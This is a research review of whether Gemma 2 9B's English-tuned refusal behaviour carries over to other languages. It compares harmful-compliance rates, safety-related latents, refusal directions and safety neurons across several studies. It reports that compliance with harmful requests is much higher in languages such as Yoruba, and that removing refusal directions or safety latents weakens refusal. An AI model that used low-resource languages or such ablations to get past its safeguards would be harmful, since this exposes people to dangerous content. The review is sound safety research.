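Google tuned Gemma 2 on English prompts and responses only, yet the instruction-tuned 9B model also refuses most harmful requests in Korean, Arabic and Thai. When researchers say that safety carries over between languages, they can mean any of three things:

1. The model recognises harm. Its activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones in the other language.
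2. The same internal signal triggers refusal in both languages.
3. The model actually refuses.

A model can detect harm in a request, refuse it, or use the same latents as in English without doing the others. It could detect that a request in Yoruba is dangerous and still answer it, or refuse in Korean through latents that have no role in English. It could also refuse without detecting any harm, by replying that it doesn't understand the language.

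### How often Gemma 2 refuses

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated 572 harmful English prompts into 13 languages and gave all the versions to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They translated the answers back into English and used a classifier to decide whether the model had complied. It complied with 0.4% of the English prompts, 7.9% of the Korean ones and 56.6% of the Yoruba ones. The rate was between 1.0% and 5.4% in the other eleven languages.

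In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on two other multilingual sets, AdvBench-x and MultiJail, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows the share of requests the model answered harmfully.

| Language | Wang and colleagues' prompts | AdvBench-x | MultiJail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.4% | 0.96% | 2.54% |
| Chinese | 3.1% | 1.15% | 9.52% |
| Korean | 7.9% | 5.00% | 14.61% |
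| Swahili | not tested | 5.18% | 14.60% |
| Bengali | not tested | 6.72% | 20.32% |
| Yoruba | 56.6% | not tested | not tested |

English is the safest language on all three sets, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the prompts. The Yoruba figure probably mixes unsafe answers with confused ones, because a classifier that sorts replies into refusal or compliance has no good category for replies based on a misreading of the question. Upadhyaya and Sikdar instead told their judges to count incoherent answers as safe, which would make a model look safer in a language it handles badly.

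Even a low rate doesn't prove that the caution came from English tuning. According to *Gemma 2*, Google also filtered the pretraining data to reduce unsafe text, and that data may contain refusals in other languages. Giving the base model the same prompts in a chat format would show how much of the caution existed before tuning.

### Latents that predict harmful and safe answers

Upadhyaya and Sikdar examined the models' internals for the second kind of transfer. They used the same eight languages and tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models as in their search for language latents. Each model answered the translated TechHazardQA questions, and three other language models voted on whether each answer was harmful. In a sample, the votes agreed with human labels about 94% of the time.

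They then scored every latent at every layer with the same signed mutual information, using the answer's label instead of the language. For each language and layer, they took the five highest-scoring latents for each kind of answer as the harmful-answer and safe-answer latents.

These labels describe the model's answers, and nearly all the questions are at least somewhat risky. A harmful-answer latent therefore tends to be more active when the model is about to comply. Upadhyaya and Sikdar sometimes call this "harm-detection", which is misleading because a latent that detected danger would probably be more active before a refusal, and so be classed with the safe-answer latents. Their study provides evidence about what precedes refusal and compliance, but very little about whether the model recognises harm.

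In Gemma, both kinds of latent were most informative in the last third of the model, layers 28 to 41, in all eight languages.

| Language | Layer where harmful-answer latents peak | Layer where safe-answer latents peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 34 | 35 |
| Chinese | 28 | 33 |
| English | 40 | 38 |
| German | 39 | 38 |
| Hindi | 39 | 38 |
| Indonesian | 39 | 37 |
| Russian | 30 | 37 |
| Vietnamese | 39 | 34 |

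Qwen's signals also peaked in the last third of its layers in every language, and Llama's did in five of eight. The safe-answer latents peak first in five languages in Gemma but usually peak second in the other models. Upadhyaya and Sikdar treat this difference as meaningful, but the two peaks are only one or two layers apart in five of Gemma's eight languages, so a slightly different sample of prompts could reverse their order.

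Gemma's low rate of harmful answers makes this harder to measure. It answered 4.71% of the Arabic test prompts harmfully. If the rate was similar on the remaining 6,245 prompts, the Arabic ranking depends on about 290 harmful answers. Mutual information also can't exceed the uncertainty in the label, which is 0.19 at a rate of 4.71% and 0.69 when the answers are evenly split. Qwen answered about half the Hindi questions harmfully, so a weaker signal in Gemma doesn't necessarily mean that its latents are less closely tied to the answer.

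### Measuring overlap between sets of latents

Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared the sets of five in two ways. The first, Jaccard overlap, was also used in the comparison of scripts. It is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of five have an overlap of 1/9 (0.111) if they share one latent and 3/7 (0.429) if they share three.

Decoder cosine similarity compares directions. The cosine of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

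DecCos(A, B) = average, over the latents in A, of the highest cosine with any latent in B

Cosine similarity can detect two latents with different index numbers that push the residual stream in nearly the same direction. It also counts shared latents, each of which has a cosine of 1 with itself, so one shared latent out of five alone adds 0.2 to the average.

In the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√3584, or 0.017, and the highest of five such cosines averages about 0.02. This is only a rough estimate of the chance level, because real decoder directions aren't random. A fairer baseline would be sets of five latents that are equally active on the same prompts but uninformative about the answer.

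Averaged over Gemma's middle layers, the safe-answer latents for German and Chinese had a Jaccard overlap of 0.429 and a decoder cosine of 0.616, the highest safe-answer similarity in those layers for any of the three models. This overlap means that the two languages shared an average of between 2.1 and 3 of their five latents, and these shared latents alone contribute 0.43 to 0.60 of the 0.616 cosine. The two languages therefore mostly use the same latents, and there is little sign that they use different latents with similar directions.

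The latents predict the answer best in the late layers, but there the overlap between safe-answer latents falls to nearly zero for most pairs of languages. The harmful-answer latents follow this pattern less consistently. For Indonesian and Vietnamese, their decoder cosine barely changes, from 0.478 in the middle layers to 0.481 in the late ones.

Topic could explain part of the sharing in the middle layers. The prompts are translations of the same questions, and the model may be more willing to answer questions on some topics than others. A latent for one of those topics would then predict in both German and Chinese whether the model answers, even if it had nothing to do with refusal. Scoring the latents within one topic at a time would test this.

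English is an outlier among the languages in all three models. In Gemma's late layers, its Jaccard overlap with any other language is at most 0.042 and its decoder cosine at most 0.101. This may be a real difference, but the other seven sets of prompts are all machine translations and could share traits of translated text that the English originals lack. Gemma probably also gives the fewest harmful answers in English, which would make the English top five the noisiest. Translating the English prompts into German and back would test whether translation explains the difference.

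### Are safety latents separate from language latents?

The same two measures can be used to assess safety-language entanglement, which is how closely a language's safety latents match the latents that identify that language. In Gemma's late layers, the harmful-answer latents and language latents did not overlap in six of the eight languages, and their decoder cosine ranged from 0.077 to 0.129. The average cosine was 0.296 in Llama and 0.345 in Qwen.

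Gemma's values are about four to six times the rough chance level, so they are low but not clearly zero. The comparison with the other models is less secure because the dictionaries differ. Upadhyaya and Sikdar used dictionaries with 16,384 latents per layer for Gemma, but trained their own for the other two models, with 32,768 latents for Llama and 114,688 for Qwen. A wider dictionary often splits one latent into several with similar directions, which could raise the decoder cosine, and the models' ranking by cosine matches their ranking by dictionary width. Repeating the Gemma measurement with Gemma Scope's 131K dictionaries would be an easy way to test how much width matters.

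### Editing safety latents in Hindi

If a safety latent is entangled with language, so that it also helps keep the model writing in Hindi, an edit meant to make the model safer might disturb the language of its answers. Upadhyaya and Sikdar tested this by setting the five harmful-answer latents for Hindi to zero during the first 100 tokens of each answer, at the layer where those latents were most informative.

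| Model | Decoder cosine with Hindi latents | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Highly fluent answers after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.041 | 10.86% | 7.54% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.518 | 27.16% | 8.21% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.541 | 50.93% | 19.64% | 79.3% |

After the edit, Gemma kept writing in Hindi, while the share of Hindi in the other models' answers fell substantially. Upadhyaya and Sikdar expected this from the cosines. But the edit also cut harmful answers by only 31% in Gemma, compared with 70% in Llama and 61% in Qwen, and a weak edit would do little damage whether or not the latents were entangled. Fluency also doesn't follow the cosines exactly, since Llama has a slightly lower cosine than Qwen but less fluent answers.

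The drops in harmful rate for Llama and Qwen may overstate the gain in safety, because the judges counted incoherent answers as safe. An edit that made some answers incoherent would lower the harmful rate without making the model safer. Counting refusals separately from incoherent answers would avoid this problem.

An opposite edit in Arabic made Gemma somewhat less safe and hardly changed the language of its answers.

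### Exchanging Vietnamese and Chinese latents

In the other main test, Upadhyaya and Sikdar removed the Vietnamese safe-answer latents at layer 19 of each model and replaced the Vietnamese harmful-answer latents with the Chinese ones while the model answered Vietnamese prompts. To measure the effect on the language of the answers, they calculated the share of lines in each answer that a language identifier recognised as Vietnamese.

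| Model | Similarity of Vietnamese and Chinese latents (Jaccard / cosine) | Harmful answers, before and after | Change in share of Vietnamese lines | Highly fluent answers after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 / 0.028 | 26.45% → 20.14% | −0.4 points | 98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.111 / 0.223 | 9.71% → 7.86% | −5.1 points | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.428 / 0.809 | 19.64% → 15.64% | −61.3 points | 64% |

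The language cost rises with the similarity between the two sets, and Upadhyaya and Sikdar conclude that the similarity predicts the cost. This is odd, because if the Vietnamese and Chinese sets were identical, exchanging one for the other would change nothing. Gemma's cosine of 0.223 also comes mostly from one shared latent, which contributes 0.2. The other four average about 0.03, close to chance.

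A better explanation for Qwen is that the latents on both sides of the exchange were close to language latents, with cosines of 0.451 for Vietnamese and 0.466 for Chinese. Upadhyaya and Sikdar checked this by repeating the Qwen test with safety latents nearly perpendicular to the language latents. The share of Vietnamese changed by only about one point, while harmful answers still fell by 2.43 points, compared with 4.00 before. I find this the most convincing result in the paper because the model, dictionary and layer stay the same. It shows that entanglement matters in Qwen, but no equivalent test exists for Gemma.

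Removing latents linked to safe answers and adding latents linked to harmful ones made harmful answers rarer in all three models, the opposite of the expected effect. Either some of these latents don't have the causal role their labels suggest, as with most of the recurring translation latents, or something else about the edit made the models more cautious.

One possible cause is the reconstruction, because the edit as described replaces the whole activation with the dictionary's version and so also discards everything the dictionary misses. The tests needed a control in which the model ran on the reconstruction with no latent changed. In Gemma, harmful answers fell by only 1.85 points. If the test used all 1,500 prompts set aside for it, and we treat the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of that difference is about one point.

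### How well the dictionaries fit the tuned model

The Gemma dictionaries were trained on the base model, but the experiments used the instruction-tuned one. Upadhyaya and Sikdar cite evidence that such dictionaries transfer well. When researchers replaced the tuned 9B model's activations on its own replies with dictionary reconstructions, base-model dictionaries raised the loss almost as little as dictionaries trained on the tuned model. However, the base-model dictionaries reconstructed the activations less faithfully, which could mean that tuning adds new features with little effect on the average loss. A feature that matters only for refusing dangerous requests could easily be one of them.

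Upadhyaya and Sikdar's choice of token adds to this concern, because they scored latents at the last token of the chat template, which would hardly have appeared in the base-model dictionaries' training data. Layer 31, in the late phase, is one of the few layers that also have dictionaries trained on the tuned model. Comparing the two kinds of dictionary there would show whether Gemma's apparent separation of safety and language also appears with the tuned-model dictionaries.

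The published encoding formula omits the threshold, which matters here too because the interventions refer to the same formula. The code probably applied the threshold at least when editing, since decoding thousands of values below it would almost certainly have turned the model's output into garbage. If the scoring code did not apply it, some of the top five latents could be ones that are never active on these prompts. Setting such a latent to zero would normally change nothing, which could help explain why the Hindi edit was so weak in Gemma.

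### One refusal direction for many languages

Wang and colleagues, also studying Gemma 2 9B, found much more sharing between languages. They studied a difference-of-means direction, the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless ones, rather than individual latents. They calculated it separately in each language from 128 prompts of each kind, choosing the layer and token position where it had the most effect on refusal. The directions for different languages were approximately parallel. Adding the English direction to Gemma's activations cut compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Removing any one of the directions calculated from English, German, Chinese or Thai prompts weakened refusal in every language.

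This is strong evidence that Gemma refuses through a similar signal in many languages. It is compatible with the finding that English safety latents have almost nothing in common with those for other languages, though the two seem to conflict. Suppose that ten latents with perpendicular directions all push the model towards refusal. In English, the first five contribute 1.1 each and the other five contribute 1.0 each, while in Korean the contributions are reversed. The two top-five sets share no latents, so their Jaccard overlap and decoder cosine are both zero, but the combined directions of all ten have a cosine of 11/11.05, or 0.995. Keeping only five latents can therefore hide nearly complete agreement if many latents contribute about equally.

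Wang and colleagues contrast harmful prompts with harmless ones, while Upadhyaya and Sikdar contrast risky questions that a model answers with those it doesn't. To connect the two studies, researchers could calculate Gemma's refusal direction in English and in Korean, and list the latents that contribute most to each.

When Wang and colleagues calculated the universal refusal direction, they left out harmful prompts that the model wasn't inclined to refuse. Their result therefore shows that when Gemma refuses in Korean, it does so in much the same way as in English, but not that a harmful Korean prompt will activate the direction strongly enough for Gemma to refuse.

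They suggest that refusals fail in other languages because the model separates harmful and harmless prompts less clearly. They measured the separation with silhouette scores, which approach 1 when two groups are compact and far apart, and are near 0 when the groups overlap.

| Language | Gemma 2 9B, silhouette | Gemma 2 9B, compliance | Llama 3.1 8B, silhouette | Llama 3.1 8B, compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
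| English | 0.306 | 0.4% | 0.496 | 1.9% |
| German | 0.288 | 1.4% | 0.218 | 3.5% |
| Chinese | 0.283 | 3.1% | 0.227 | 11.9% |
| Thai | 0.276 | 4.5% | 0.241 | 10.0% |
| Yoruba | 0.230 | 56.6% | 0.317 | 82.9% |

In Gemma, the order of the languages fits the explanation, but the silhouette score falls only slightly from Thai to Yoruba while compliance with harmful prompts rises more than twelvefold. In Llama, Yoruba has a better silhouette score than German but by far the highest compliance. Wang and colleagues attribute this to harmful Yoruba prompts forming a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. If so, the silhouette score is a poor measure of the separation that matters for refusal.

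The scores are some evidence that Gemma detects harm in all five languages. However, the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so the scores may partly reflect differences in topic and style. The English-trained toxicity classifiers worked well in Russian but poorly in Chinese, which suggests that Gemma's representation of toxicity is only partly shared between languages.

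### Shared safety neurons

Two studies from 2026 look for the parts of a model that carry safety from English into other languages. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified, for each language, the neurons in the attention layers that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for handling ordinary ones. They call a neuron shared if they identified it in both English and another language. Miao and colleagues did a similar analysis of MLP neurons and the connections between them, which they call pathways.

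Neither study reports a direct causal test of the shared parts in Gemma 2. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, Zhang and colleagues found that disrupting the shared neurons weakened refusal more than disrupting random ones, but only about a sixth to a third as much as disrupting each language's full set. The shared neurons therefore contribute to safety in other languages, but their effect is too small to justify the paper's description of them as the "backbone".

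The retraining experiments do include Gemma 2 9B. Both groups trained the model on harmful requests paired with safe answers in several languages, changing only the parts they had identified in English. The table gives the average share of harmful answers across languages. LoRA is a standard method that retrains a model through small added matrices, without first locating anything related to safety.

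| Study | What the training changed | AdvBench-x | MultiJail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | Nothing | 7.77% | 10.93% |
| Zhang and colleagues | English safety neurons | 0.33% | 1.59% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Equally many random neurons | 1.48% | 5.12% |
| Miao and colleagues | English safety pathways | 0.24% | 2.54% |
| Miao and colleagues | Equally many random pathways | 3.73% | 9.61% |
| Miao and colleagues | LoRA matrices | 0.38% | 2.54% |

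Zhang and colleagues describe the gains from random neurons as marginal, but in Gemma they amount to 85% of the improvement on AdvBench-x and 62% on MultiJail. Most of the benefit must have come from the training data. Random pathways did worse in the other study, but LoRA nearly matched the selected ones. (Zhang and colleagues report that LoRA made Gemma much worse on MultiJail. Their figures for Gemma and Llama are identical to two decimal places on both benchmarks, so one pair is probably a copying error.)

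Because the training data included the test languages, we can learn little about transfer from these results. Miao and colleagues also ran a better test, leaving one language out of the training data and then testing the model on it. Averaged over Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali, the unmodified model gave harmful answers to 3.66% of the AdvBench-x requests and 10.10% of the MultiJail ones. After the training, these shares were 0.66% and 3.87%. The share fell for every language on both sets. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain, since the paper gives two rates for the unmodified model on Bengali MultiJail prompts, 20.32% in one comparison and 13.02% in another. Still, this is good evidence that safety training in some languages makes Gemma refuse more in others.

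Safety training in English alone may not be enough to make a model safe in other languages. Zhang and colleagues found that retraining on only English safety data made Gemma less safe on average, although it made Llama much safer. I would not put much weight on the Gemma result. In the same study, retraining the whole model cut Gemma's MMLU score from 79% to 13%, well below chance, so the training setup could evidently damage Gemma badly.

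### Languages with little training text

The evidence for transfer is weakest in languages that the models handle poorly, and most of it comes from models other than Gemma 2. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions and also wrote versions adapted to local culture. For each language they calculated a harmful-minus-harmless direction and measured how much of the English direction it recovers:

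retained = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

The retained share was below 10% in eleven of twelve combinations of language and model, and negative in several. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Adapting the questions to local culture changed these figures only slightly, so unfamiliar references can't be the main problem.

Oppong and colleagues present this as evidence against a universal representation of harm, but it conflicts less with the work on refusal directions than it seems. Wang and colleagues claim universality only for languages in which a model already refuses reliably, so they exclude Yoruba. They also exclude prompts that the model wasn't inclined to refuse, whereas Oppong and colleagues don't describe doing this. The choice of layer may matter too. In Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues found the closest agreement between languages around layer 12,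 while Oppong and colleagues looked at layers 14 to 24.

A model may still represent harm internally when its refusal signal is weak. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found that, in three models other than Gemma 2, harm can often still be read from the activations in lower-resource languages even where refusal fails.

If the model can refuse but nothing triggers it, adding a refusal signal to its activations should help. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, tried this in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models by raising each activation's component along the English refusal direction to at least a set minimum. In Mistral 7B, this increased refusals of harmful requests by 75 percentage points in Igala and 25 in Yoruba, while the model refused 6% and 8% of harmless requests. In Llama 3 8B, refusals also rose sharply, but the model refused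 nearly every harmless request too. In a manual check, many refusals from the smaller models turned out to be statements that the model didn't understand the language. These prevent a harmful answer, but they aren't evidence that the model recognised the harm.

The real conflict between the studies is over Arabic. Faruna reports that the English direction fails in Arabic in every model, usually making refusals rarer, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it affects refusal in all their languages, including Arabic. Faruna's figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. Llama 3 8B refuses 90% of harmful Arabic requests without steering, but one table reports a gain of 21 points, which would bring the total to 111%. The two studies also disagree on unsteered rates. Faruna has Qwen2.5 7B refusing 11% of harmful Arabic requests, while Wang and colleagues' compliance rate of 16.3% implies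 that it refuses about 84%. Because the gap is that large before any steering, the studies must differ in their prompts, model versions or way of counting refusals, and any of these could produce the Arabic exception. Only Wang and colleagues report an Arabic result for the English direction in Gemma 2 9B, and it supports transfer.
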